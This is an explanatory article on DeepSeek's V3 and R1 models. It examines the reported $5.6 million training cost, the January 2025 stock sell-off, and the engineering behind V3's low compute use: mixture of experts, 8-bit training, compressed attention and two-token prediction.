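# DeepSeek-V3 and R1: Can a Lean Lab Reach the AI Frontier Cheaply?

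## What DeepSeek released and what people concluded from it

DeepSeek is a Chinese company in Hangzhou that develops large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. In December 2024 and January 2025 it released two models, V3 and R1, which came close to the best American systems. It reported that V3's final training run, which produced the released model, cost about $5.6 million. American technology companies were then spending billions of dollars on AI chips. Many people concluded that a small team could build some of the best AI for very little money.

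### A hedge fund's research lab

DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses mathematical models to make its trading decisions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied information engineering at Zhejiang University and set up the fund with two classmates in 2016. By 2019 it managed more than 10 billion yuan (roughly $1.4 billion), and by 2021 all its strategies used AI. High-Flyer was also buying Nvidia chips in bulk for AI work well before DeepSeek existed.

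In April 2023 High-Flyer announced a research group that would pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human abilities, and stay out of the trading business. That July the group became a separate company, DeepSeek, which High-Flyer owned and funded, with Liang as chief executive. Venture capitalists had been reluctant to invest because they doubted they could sell their stakes at a profit any time soon. DeepSeek therefore had no outside investors pressing for revenue, and in 2024 it said it had no immediate plans to commercialize its research. It hired many of its researchers straight out of Chinese universities.

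Before V3, DeepSeek released a coding model and a general language model in November 2023, and V2 in May 2024. V2 already contained the main design ideas of V3, and its low price set off a price war among Chinese AI providers. The company was still obscure outside China when investors around the world took notice of it. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* that little was known about it.

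### The two models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its output depends on its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A large model has hundreds of billions of them.

Training has two stages. In pre-training, developers run an enormous amount of text through the model and adjust its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token. This produces a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but has not yet learned to follow instructions. Post-training turns it into something people can use. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

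DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024 and described it in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many sub-networks, only a few of which process each token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, called active parameters, on each token. The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation training takes. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens.

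The computing used for that training can be measured in two common units, FLOP and GPU-hours. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A standard rule of thumb is six FLOP per active parameter per token, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for V3's pre-training. DeepSeek used GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip (a GPU, or graphics processing unit) working for one hour. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips supplied about 49,000 GPU-hours a day. Each trillion tokens needed 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on the cluster, so pre-training took under two months. The later stages brought the total to 2.788 million GPU-hours. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. In the same paragraph of the report, DeepSeek warns that this figure leaves out earlier research and experiments.

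The chips were Nvidia H800s. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale to China of chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. To get under the second limit, Nvidia slowed the connections to other chips on its leading AI chip, the H100, and sold the result in China as the H800. A single H800 does the arithmetic for AI training at essentially the same speed as an H100, but its slower connections are a handicap when thousands of chips have to work on one model together. In October 2023 the United States extended the ban to cover the H800, so Chinese buyers had only some months to get it legally.

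R1 followed on 20 January 2025, two months after a preview version. It is a reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the best-known model of this kind, o1, the previous September. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company trained R1 from V3's base model, largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. DeepSeek advertised R1 on its official WeChat account as 20 to 50 times cheaper to use than o1, depending on the task. This compares what customers pay, so it reveals little about what R1 cost to make, and the $5.576 million figure covers only V3.

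Both models have open weights, so anyone can download the parameters and, with enough chips, run the models on their own hardware. Outsiders can therefore confirm the parameter count and test how well V3 and R1 perform. DeepSeek did not release the training data, and the numbers of training tokens and GPU-hours come only from its own account, although outsiders can check whether those numbers are consistent with each other.

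### The last week of January 2025

R1 came with a free chatbot app, and by Monday 27 January the app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. On the same day investors sold technology shares around the world. Shares in Nvidia, whose chips dominate AI training, fell by $24.20, or 17.0%, to $118.42, according to Carew and colleagues. The fall took $593 billion off the company's market value, though The Edge Singapore put the loss at $589 billion. The difference probably comes from the closing price, which NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* gives as $118.58, 16 cents higher. Across about 24.5 billion shares, that is worth about $4 billion.

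On either count it was the largest one-day loss any company had suffered on Wall Street, more than double the previous record of $279 billion, which Nvidia had set the September before. Two widely reported falls in the autumn of 2026 were smaller. *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout* (Miller, 2026) reported that Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion on 29 October. *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record* (Puri, 2026) put Nvidia's loss in one session a week later at about $448 billion.

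The pattern of losses gives a fair idea of what investors thought the news meant. The figures are again from Carew and colleagues:

| Company | Business | Change on 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | data centre equipment | −29.9% |
| Vistra | electricity | −28.3% |
| Constellation Energy | electricity | −20.8% |
| Broadcom | chips | −17.4% |
| Nvidia | chips | −17.0% |
| Alphabet | AI models, search, cloud | −4.2% |
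| Microsoft | software, cloud, backer of OpenAI | −2.1% |

The heavy losses fell on the firms that sell chips, equipment and power. Investors seem to have bet that good AI would need much less computing than they had assumed. Alphabet and Microsoft should have fared worse if the main fear had been that American AI companies would lose customers to a Chinese rival. Days earlier, AI shares had rallied when President Donald Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure.

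The market's reaction is evidence of what people believed, but not of what V3 had cost. It was also oddly timed for a response to the $5.6 million figure, which had been public for about a month. R1 and the app were new, and they brought the figure to the attention of people who had never heard of V3.

Individual commentators were mostly more careful than the market. On 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite launch that shocked the United States into the space race. He was referring to the model's quality and the rivalry with China, not its cost. Trump said on 27 January that DeepSeek should be a "wakeup call", and might turn out to be a good thing. Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at the investment firm Annex Wealth Management, came closest to the view that moved share prices, though he stated it conditionally. He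 said that day that if DeepSeek really was a better product, it could mean "less demand for chips" and less need for power plants and large data centres. The bluntest claim was a 19 January headline on the Chinese portal QQ.com, which said that Liang had surpassed OpenAI with only a hundred Chinese programmers.

Some analysts immediately disagreed with the market's reaction. Cantor, an American financial firm, told clients on the Monday that the idea of a peak in spending on GPUs was "farthest from the truth", and that progress in AI would increase the industry's demand for computing. Daniel Morgan, a portfolio manager at Synovus Trust, also thought the sell-off was overdone, because he said DeepSeek's model was meant for phones and PCs rather than data centres. This was a poor reason, since a model with 671 billion parameters runs on servers even when people use it from a phone or PC.

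### Six claims in one

Much of the confusion came from small changes in wording. DeepSeek had given the cost of one training run. NBC DFW reported that the model took less than $6 million "to build", which a reader would naturally take to cover everything. It is then easy to conclude that AI of this quality costs $6 million, and then that anyone with $6 million can have it. The popular conclusion contains at least six claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

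1. The final training run was cheap. This concerns only V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours and the price DeepSeek put on them.
2. The whole effort was cheap. Here the bill also includes the experiments that prepared the run, the purchase of the chips, the salaries, and the work of turning V3 into R1. DeepSeek never made this claim, and the warning in its own report points the other way.
3. DeepSeek was a lean lab, that is, a developer with far fewer staff, chips and funds than the leading labs of its time. A well-equipped lab can also carry out a cheap run, so the cost of V3's training cannot settle the matter.
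4. The models were at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. Outsiders can normally compare only released models. A newcomer may match everything the public can use and still be behind what the leading labs are testing internally.
5. Others could do the same. For this to hold, DeepSeek's result must not have depended on people, hardware or know-how that the next small lab would lack. Liang himself took an optimistic view of followers' chances in general: in July 2024 he told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that keeping a technology closed only delays others for a time.
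6. A small actor could therefore take the lead. The "therefore" carries a lot of weight, because V3 and R1 arrived after OpenAI and others had shown that models of this kind were possible. Catching up at low cost is compatible with the first arrival being very expensive.

The sixth claim matters well beyond the AI business because some arguments about the dangers of advanced AI suppose that a small project, possibly a secret one, could suddenly pull ahead of everyone else and gain decisive power over them. If taking the lead costs billions of dollars and requires huge numbers of chips, few organizations can try, and others have a good chance of noticing. At a few million dollars, thousands of firms and wealthy individuals whom nobody is watching could afford to try.

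## How the $5.6 million figure was calculated

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists the GPU-hours and the price behind the $5.576 million in a table near its start, with the hours split by training stage. The last column below converts those hours into time on the 2,048-chip cluster.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | Time on the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million | 54.2 days |
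| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million | 2.4 days |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million | 2.4 hours |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million | 56.7 days |

Pre-training makes up about 96% of the total. Its GPU-hour count is exactly 14.8 trillion tokens times 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion, so DeepSeek probably multiplied a rounded rate by the number of tokens instead of adding up logged hours. If so, the count leaves out any time the chips were idle. That cannot have been much, because DeepSeek says pre-training took less than two months and it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model and repeat work.

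A later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), allows a better check. It reports that one training step took 19.926 seconds on 2,048 chips. For most of pre-training, each step covered 15,360 passages of 4,096 tokens, or about 63 million tokens. That gives 272.8 billion tokens a day, which matches the daily rate in the paper. At this speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54.3 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours. These are still DeepSeek's own measurements, but the GPU-hours calculated from the step time agree with the total DeepSeek originally reported to within a fraction of a percent.

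Context extension taught the model to handle texts of up to 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek used two rounds of 1,000 steps each, totaling about 126 billion tokens. Each token took roughly five times as many GPU-hours as in pre-training. An increase is expected because the model relates each token to the ones before it, and tokens in long texts have many more before them.

### Two dollars an hour

In the table's caption, DeepSeek presents the $2 rent as an assumption and does not say that it paid this rate. It calls the machines "our cluster", and *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that the company mostly runs its own data centres. Market rent is a sensible way to value eight weeks' use of a cluster, since over the years it has to cover the owner's purchase price, electricity and upkeep. But an owner has to buy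 the chips first, which costs far more than $5.6 million.

Published rents for the H100, the unrestricted version of the H800, give an idea of how much the choice of price matters. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a one-year contract cost $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. TechSpot reported that a glut of computing capacity in China had pushed the monthly rent of an eight-chip server from a high of around 180,000 yuan ($25,141) down to 75,000 yuan (about $10,345). If the server runs all month, those rents come to about $4.30 and $1.77 per GPU-hour.

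| Price basis | Per GPU-hour | Cost of V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's assumption | $2.00 | $5.6 million |
| H100, one-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $4.7 million |
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $6.6 million |
| H100 server in China, after the fall | $1.77 | $4.9 million |
| H100 server in China, at the earlier high | $4.30 | $12.0 million |

None of these prices is a quote for an H800 in late 2024, so they give only a plausible range. Even the highest would only roughly double the bill, so the run could have cost $50 million or $500 million only if it used far more GPU hours than DeepSeek reported.

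### Did DeepSeek understate the hours?

Some prominent people suspected that DeepSeek was hiding something. On the day of the stock market sell-off, Fortune (2025) reported that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, had told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not talk about them because of American export controls. Elon Musk, who ran the rival AI developer xAI, replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview.

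DeepSeek had a motive to look frugal. Before R1 was released, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the AI institute Ai2, wrote in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that "we can do way more than you with less" was a natural story for a Chinese company short of chips to tell.

But the number of chips a company owns is a poor guide to how many chip-hours one training run took. A lab with 50,000 chips can train a model on 2,048 of them and use the rest for other things. Patel and colleagues also estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, though they thought only about 10,000 were H100s. They still accepted $6 million as the cost of chip time for pre-training, but objected to treating it as the cost of the whole model. Using secret H100s wouldn't have changed the hours much either, because the H100 and H800 do AI arithmetic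 at essentially the same speed.

Soon after R1 came out, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, checked the hours against the amount of arithmetic the training required. It started from an estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3's pre-training, based on the rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token. Two of the six, a multiplication and an addition, are used to run the token through the model, and the other four are used to work out how to adjust the parameters.

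The reported 2.664 million GPU-hours equal about 9.6 billion GPU-seconds, so each chip averaged about 343 trillion useful FLOP per second. Epoch AI assumed the H800's theoretical top speed was 1,500 trillion FLOP per second. Utilization, the share of that speed used for training arithmetic, was therefore about 23%.

If DeepSeek had reported too few hours, the same arithmetic would have to fit into less time, and the chips would seem to have run faster than engineers can achieve in practice. The reported hours instead imply a utilization of 23%, which is unimpressive. A better-tuned run could have finished in fewer hours, which is why Epoch AI called the reported numbers "if anything high" for a model of this design. If DeepSeek had secretly used ten times as many hours on the same training, utilization would have been about 2%, a very poor result for a team that had plainly put great effort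 into its software.

In a mixture of experts, the sub-networks sit on different chips, so the chips have to send tokens back and forth. V3 sends each token to eight selected sub-networks in each of 58 layers. Epoch AI estimated that the outgoing traffic alone would take more than 11 days if all of it went over the network between servers. Return traffic and the parameter adjustments multiply this several times, so communication could easily have taken longer than the 55 days of the run. DeepSeek avoided most of the delay, partly by sending data while the chips were calculating.

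### Which chip, and which top speed

The 23% depends on the chip's assumed top speed. Epoch AI assumed that DeepSeek had the PCIe version of the H800, which plugs into a standard server slot. Zhao and colleagues say it was the SXM version, a faster module. The chip also calculates about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones, and DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most but not all of V3's multiplications. The engineers' figures imply a top speed of about 990 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and so about 1,980 trillion in 8-bit.

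They also counted the arithmetic differently. The rule of six gives 222 billion FLOP per token. Zhao and colleagues put it at about 250 billion, because they included the work of relating tokens to one another. The same run can therefore have any of these utilizations:

| Arithmetic per token | Assumed top speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 222 billion FLOP | 1,500 (PCIe, 8-bit) | 23% |
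| 222 billion FLOP | 1,980 (SXM, 8-bit) | 17% |
| 250 billion FLOP | 1,980 (SXM, 8-bit) | 19% |
| 250 billion FLOP | 990 (SXM, 16-bit) | 39% |

Correcting the chip version strengthens Epoch AI's argument, because a faster chip could have done more work in the reported hours. DeepSeek's own figure of 39% is much higher mainly because DeepSeek measured the chips against their slower 16-bit speed.

Comparing V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, avoids having to choose a top speed. Meta needed 30.8 million GPU-hours, 11.6 times as many as V3's pre-training, for a similar number of tokens. Meta's model uses every parameter for every token, so each token took 9.8 times as much arithmetic as in V3, by Zhao and colleagues' count. That accounts for most of the gap, so DeepSeek's chips did not have to run much faster than Meta's.

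More direct evidence came from Nvidia, whose engineers ran V3's architecture on 1,024 H100s for *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). Each chip processed 1,412 tokens per second, while DeepSeek's reported hours imply about 1,540. At Nvidia's speed, V3's pre-training would have taken 2.9 million GPU-hours, 9% more than DeepSeek reported. This was a speed test, not a full training run. The engineers forced the model to spread tokens evenly over its sub-networks, which avoids some delays, and they used communication software that DeepSeek had since published. Even so, Nvidia came within a tenth of DeepSeek's reported speed on very similar chips, so that speed was achievable.

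All these checks assume that DeepSeek reported the 14.8 trillion tokens accurately. It could in principle have understated the tokens and the GPU hours in the same proportion, and the arithmetic would still work out. Some people doubted that V3 could perform so well with so little computing. Llama 3 70B, a smaller Meta model, used about twice as much and did significantly worse on tests. Epoch AI attributed the difference to V3's better design, and perhaps to better data. It found no evidence of underreporting and noted that 14.8 trillion tokens was in line with other models of this scale. That conclusion seems right, though it depends partly on a judgement about how much computing a better design can save.

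### From one run to "the cost of the model"

DeepSeek said the figure covers only V3's "official training" and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment changes or removes one component to measure its effect. DeepSeek could have made this caveat more prominent. It appears in the introduction, after a sentence that calls the $5.576 million "our total training costs", and the paper's abstract gives the GPU-hours for V3's "full training" without the caveat.

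Still, it was mostly the public who misread the figure. On 28 January, an item in Fortune (2025) said DeepSeek claimed to have developed R1 "at a cost of only $6 million", but the figure was for V3.

Before R1 made the number famous, Lambert had written that it was "deceptive" to calculate the model's cost from the market price of the final run's chips, though he thought the GPU-hours were a very useful measure of how efficiently DeepSeek trained. He first wrote that the cited numbers were "not yet true". After a reader pointed him to DeepSeek's own statement, he added a note saying he mostly meant the public's reaction.

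His example was Tülu 3, a set of models from Ai2. His team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before it was happy with the method, and a table like DeepSeek's would count only one of them. This makes it easier to believe that V3's post-training took only 5,000 GPU-hours, or about two and a half hours on the cluster. That figure covers carrying out a method DeepSeek had already worked out, and it leaves out building an early R1-type model whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3's reasoning. For pre-training, Interconnects guessed that the experiments took two to four times as much computing as the run itself.

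Lambert argued that if DeepSeek had released its training data and code along with the model, other people could take the cost at face value, because they could repeat the run without first having to discover how to do it. Since DeepSeek had not, he expected it to be a few years before others could train a model as good as V3 for about $5.5 million.

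## How V3 was trained with so little computing

V3 needed less chip time than Llama 3.1 405B almost entirely because its training took less arithmetic, not because its chips ran faster. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) puts that model's pre-training at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which means it averaged about 342 trillion FLOP per second per chip. V3 averaged 343 trillion.

V3 needs little arithmetic because it uses only a small part of its network on each token. But this design requires the chips to exchange far more data, which could have left them idle much of the time. DeepSeek kept them busy by calculating with 8-bit numbers and transferring data during the calculations. It also trained V3 to predict two tokens at a time, hoping it would learn more from the same text. V3's compressed form of attention mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run.

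### Mixture of experts

V3 has 61 layers. It represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, which every layer updates in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In a dense model such as Llama, the feed-forward network applies all its parameters to every token. In 58 of V3's layers, DeepSeek replaced the single feed-forward network with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One shared expert processes every token. The other 256 are routed experts, and only eight of them process any given token.

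Each expert has about 44 million parameters (three tables of 7,168 × 2,048). Epoch AI multiplied this by 256 experts and 58 layers and got about 653 billion, so nearly all of V3's 671 billion parameters are in the routed experts. The nine experts that process a token in each layer add up to about 23 billion parameters across the 58 layers. Attention and the other parts that always run make up the rest of the 37 billion active parameters.

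The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the rule for choosing the eight experts in a layer:

1. Every routed expert has its own list of 7,168 numbers, eᵢ, which training adjusts. The model multiplies eᵢ by the token's list u, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It then converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1: sᵢ = sigmoid(u · eᵢ).
2. The model adds a bias bᵢ to each score and selects the eight experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ.
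3. It runs the token through those eight experts and weights each output by sᵢ divided by the sum of the eight selected scores. It adds the weighted outputs and the shared expert's output to u.

The bias keeps the work evenly spread among the experts. Otherwise a few experts can end up with most of the tokens, while the rest get too little training to become useful. The chips that hold the busy experts also keep the other chips waiting. Developers usually prevent this imbalance with an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven loads added to the training objective. But a strong penalty makes the model worse, because training then favors even loads at the expense of good predictions.

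DeepSeek instead adjusted the bias separately from the training objective. After each training step, it lowered bᵢ by 0.001 for every overloaded expert and raised it by the same amount for every underloaded one. The bias affects which experts the model selects, but not how much weight their outputs get.

To compare the methods, DeepSeek trained a 229-billion-parameter model with each on 578 billion tokens. The bias raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7% to 74.5%, and on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 40.2% to 46.3%. It lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 68.3% to 67.2%.

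The benefit may come from balancing the experts' loads over a whole batch of text passages rather than from the bias itself. The conventional penalty balanced loads within each passage, which left experts less room to specialize. When DeepSeek applied a penalty to whole batches in smaller models, it worked just as well as the bias. V3 also kept a weak auxiliary loss, a very small penalty against extreme imbalance within a passage.

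A mixture of experts reduces the arithmetic a model does but not the memory it needs. At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek's H800s have 80 gigabytes each, so the model does not fit on a server with eight of them. The smallest setup DeepSeek recommended for serving many users has 32 chips for reading prompts and 320 for generating answers, and DeepSeek acknowledged that this could be a burden for small teams. For a single user, however, Zhao and colleagues mention software that runs the complete model at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server costing about $10,000.

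### Sending tokens to the experts

DeepSeek spread the routed experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. Most tokens therefore have to travel to other chips and back in each of the 58 layers. Epoch AI reached its 11-day estimate for the outgoing trips, which assumes that all of them cross the network between servers, as follows:

- Sending one token to one expert takes 7,168 numbers of two bytes each, or 14,336 bytes.
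- With eight experts in each of 58 layers, that comes to about 6.65 million bytes per token.
- For 14.8 trillion tokens, the total is about 10²⁰ bytes.
- The network can deliver about 50 billion bytes per second to each of the 2,048 chips, or about 10¹⁴ bytes per second altogether.
- The transfers therefore take about a million seconds, or 11 days.

The experts' results then have to be sent back, and calculating the parameter adjustments requires another trip in each direction. The four trips would take about 45 days in total. Zhao and colleagues put the network's realistic speed at 40 billion bytes per second, not 50. At that speed the transfers would take about 56 days, slightly longer than all of V3's pre-training.

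DeepSeek reduced this traffic in two ways. It sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved the outgoing data, though the results still came back as 16-bit numbers. It also used the links inside each server, which are about 3.2 times as fast as the network. Each token crossed the network at most once per server, and the links inside the server then passed it to the right chips.

The second method works best when a token's eight experts are on few servers. If the model picked experts at random, they would be on an average of about 5.3 of the eight servers. DeepSeek limited each token to four servers. The model adds up the two highest expert scores on each server, picks the four servers with the highest totals, and chooses all eight experts from those. This can exclude an expert with a high score. Zhao and colleagues say DeepSeek checked how its routing method affected accuracy,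 but give no separate figure for the effect.

By the same rough calculation, 8-bit sending and the four-server limit together cut the 56 days to about 21. The real figure was probably higher, because the calculation assumes that the network always ran at full speed and ignores the forwarding inside servers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says communication took about as long as computation. If the chips had done one after the other, they would have spent about half their time waiting for data.

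DeepSeek solved this with a scheduling method called DualPipe. In training, each batch of text passes forward through the layers to produce predictions, then backward to work out how to adjust the parameters. DualPipe pairs a batch going forward with another going backward, so that a chip can transfer data for one while it does the arithmetic for the other. DeepSeek divided each layer's work into attention, sending data to the experts, the experts' calculations, and returning the results, and ordered these steps so that transfers always overlapped with arithmetic.

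DeepSeek divided the model's layers among 16 groups of chips, which work like stations on an assembly line. Groups at the far end normally have nothing to do until the first batch reaches them. DualPipe shortens the wait by feeding batches in from both ends. Zhao and colleagues reported that chips still stood idle for 2.06 seconds of each 19.9-second training step.

Transferring data during calculations also takes up part of the chip, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of each H800's 132 processing units for communication. Its engineers wrote some of the communication code in PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language, so that transfers would interfere less with the calculations. Since communication and computation take equal time, overlapping them perfectly could at most halve the training time. DeepSeek published no timing of V3 without DualPipe, so the actual gain is unknown.

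### 8-bit training

Almost all the arithmetic in training is multiplying large tables of numbers. Using 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones roughly doubles the chip's theoretical speed and halves the memory the numbers take up. But eight bits can distinguish at most 256 values, so rounding errors are much larger.

Outliers make the rounding worse. Because 8-bit numbers also cover a narrow range, software normally scales a whole table so that its largest entry just fits. If one entry is much larger than the rest, the scaling pushes the others towards zero, where many round to the same value. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so that an outlier affects only its own group. A group is a strip of 128 numbers from one token for the data passing through the network, and a block of 128 × 128 for the parameters.

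The shape of the groups mattered. When DeepSeek tried square blocks for the error signals that travel backward through the network, a 16-billion-parameter model diverged, meaning that it got worse with training instead of better. DeepSeek attributes this to the signals varying greatly from token to token, so that one scale cannot suit every token in a block.

Errors also build up when the chip adds the products. Each entry in the result is a sum of thousands of products, and the H800's fastest circuits keep only about 14 bits of the running total. In a test with 4,096 products per sum, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek moved the running total to more precise 32-bit circuits after every 128 products. The chip can keep multiplying while it does this, so it loses little time. The most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the choice of experts, kept 16-bit or 32-bit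 numbers.

DeepSeek tested the method by training two models, each in an 8-bit and a 16-bit version. One had about 16 billion parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had about 230 billion and trained on 0.9 trillion. In both cases the 8-bit version's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says random variation between training runs can easily cause differences of that size.

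This is good evidence, but V3 has nearly three times as many parameters as the larger test model and trained on 16 times as many tokens. Small errors could have added up over the longer run. Nobody has trained a 16-bit V3 for comparison, though V3's training was stable and its test results show no obvious damage.

The gain in speed from 8-bit arithmetic is harder to measure. Meta's chips did as much useful work per second as DeepSeek's while using 16-bit arithmetic, so the extra speed seems to have offset the delays and overheads of V3's mixture of experts. Without it, V3's training would probably have taken considerably longer.

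### Compressed attention

When a model generates text, it compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Each comparison uses a key, which determines how relevant the earlier token is, and a value, which contains the information to pass on. Software stores the keys and values so that the model does not have to recalculate them for each new token. V3 makes 128 such comparisons in parallel in each layer, and each key and each value consists of 128 numbers. Storing them for all layers as 16-bit numbers would take about 4 megabytes per token.

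V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores a short summary of each token instead of its full keys and values. In each layer, a table of trained parameters compresses the token's 7,168 numbers to 512, and other tables reconstruct the keys and values from those when the model needs them. Another 64 numbers encode the token's position in the text. V3 therefore stores 576 numbers in each of its 61 layers, or about 70 kilobytes per token.

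Llama 3.1 405B saves memory more simply, by sharing each set of keys and values among 16 comparisons, but it still needs 516 kilobytes per token. For a text of 128,000 tokens, V3 stores about 9 gigabytes and Llama about 66. Patel and colleagues put the reduction at 93.3% compared with standard attention. V3's dimensions imply a larger one, about 98%, compared with storing every key and value in full.

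Compressed attention matters most when people use the model. To generate each token, a chip has to read everything it has stored about the earlier tokens, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. In pre-training, the model processes all the tokens of a passage at once, so it does not have to reread stored data for each one. Compressed attention therefore cannot explain much of the low GPU-hour count.

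Compressed attention may have helped indirectly by making the model better. In DeepSeek's experiments with V2, it gave better results than sharing keys and values, although Epoch AI was unsure how far to trust those experiments. It also makes reinforcement learning more efficient, because the model has to generate a lot of text during that training.

The drawback of V3's attention design is that it needs extra arithmetic during generation. Epoch AI estimated that V3's attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the model once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens. In Llama 3 70B, this happens at about 50,000 tokens.

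### Predicting two tokens at once

DeepSeek trained V3 to predict the next two tokens rather than only the next one. It added a layer that predicts the second token from the main model's output and the correct next token. Errors in this second prediction counted 30% as much as next-token errors over the first 10 trillion tokens of training, and 10% as much afterwards. This is meant to give the model more to learn from each passage, and may also teach it to prepare for what comes later in the text.

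The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares models trained with and without this extra task:

| Test | 16 billion parameters: without | 16 billion: with | 229 billion parameters: without | 229 billion: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 20.7 | 26.8 | 44.5 | 53.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 25.4 | 31.4 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 10.7 | 12.6 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
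| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 50.0 | 53.3 | 67.5 | 66.6 |

The models improved most at programming. In the larger model, the gains in mathematics were small and the MMLU score fell slightly. Neither model became noticeably better at predicting ordinary text. DeepSeek did not estimate how much more computing the same improvement would have required without the extra task.

After training, DeepSeek can remove the extra layer, so it need not make the model more expensive to run, or keep it to speed up generation. If kept, the layer predicts the second token and the main model checks it. The prediction is right 85% to 90% of the time, which lets V3 generate text about 1.8 times as fast.

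### What was new

Much of this design was older than V3. Google researchers described a mixture of experts for large language models in 2017. V2 already combined many small experts with shared ones, used compressed attention, and limited how many devices each token could go to. A team that included several DeepSeek researchers had published the bias method in August 2024. Predicting several upcoming tokens came from a 2024 paper by Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues, although DeepSeek predicted them one after another instead of independently. DualPipe also built on published methods, including one that feeds batches in from both ends of the pipeline.

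DeepSeek's 8-bit training was new mainly in that DeepSeek published how it worked. Zhao and colleagues say no earlier large open-weight model had been trained with 8-bit arithmetic, but Patel and colleagues reported that leading American labs had been training this way for some time. The fine-grained scaling and the frequent transfers to 32-bit circuits were real contributions. DeepSeek also showed that all these techniques could work together in one very large model, which had been far from certain.

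It is unclear whether V3 was more efficient than the best American models. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had made advances that leading labs had not yet made, and expected those labs to copy them almost immediately. Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was still behind OpenAI and Anthropic in software efficiency. Neither could check, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish how they train their models.

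### How far the chip restrictions shaped the design

American export controls, sometimes credited with forcing DeepSeek to become efficient, did influence V3's design. The links between chips inside an H800 server run at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 in an H100 server. This made it impractical for DeepSeek to split each multiplication among the chips of a server, as Meta did with Llama, because the chips would have had to exchange partial results constantly. DeepSeek therefore needed other ways to fit the training into memory, such as recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

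The controls also seem to have limited the size of the cluster. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the actual number to just over two thousand.

However, most of V3's techniques would have been useful on H100s too. The bottleneck in Epoch AI's example is the network between servers, and DeepSeek's network was as fast per chip as Meta's, at 400 gigabits per second. The whole chip generation, including the H100, is limited to 14-bit running totals. Using fewer parameters per token reduces the arithmetic needed on any chip.

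The small size of the cluster may have mattered more than the H800's slow links. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 H100s and chose a dense model because it expected training to be more stable. DeepSeek, with a training cluster of about 2,000 chips, had a much stronger reason to accept the complications of a mixture of experts. This is an inference from their circumstances, and V2 and V3 might have looked much the same without export controls.

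### How much the design saved

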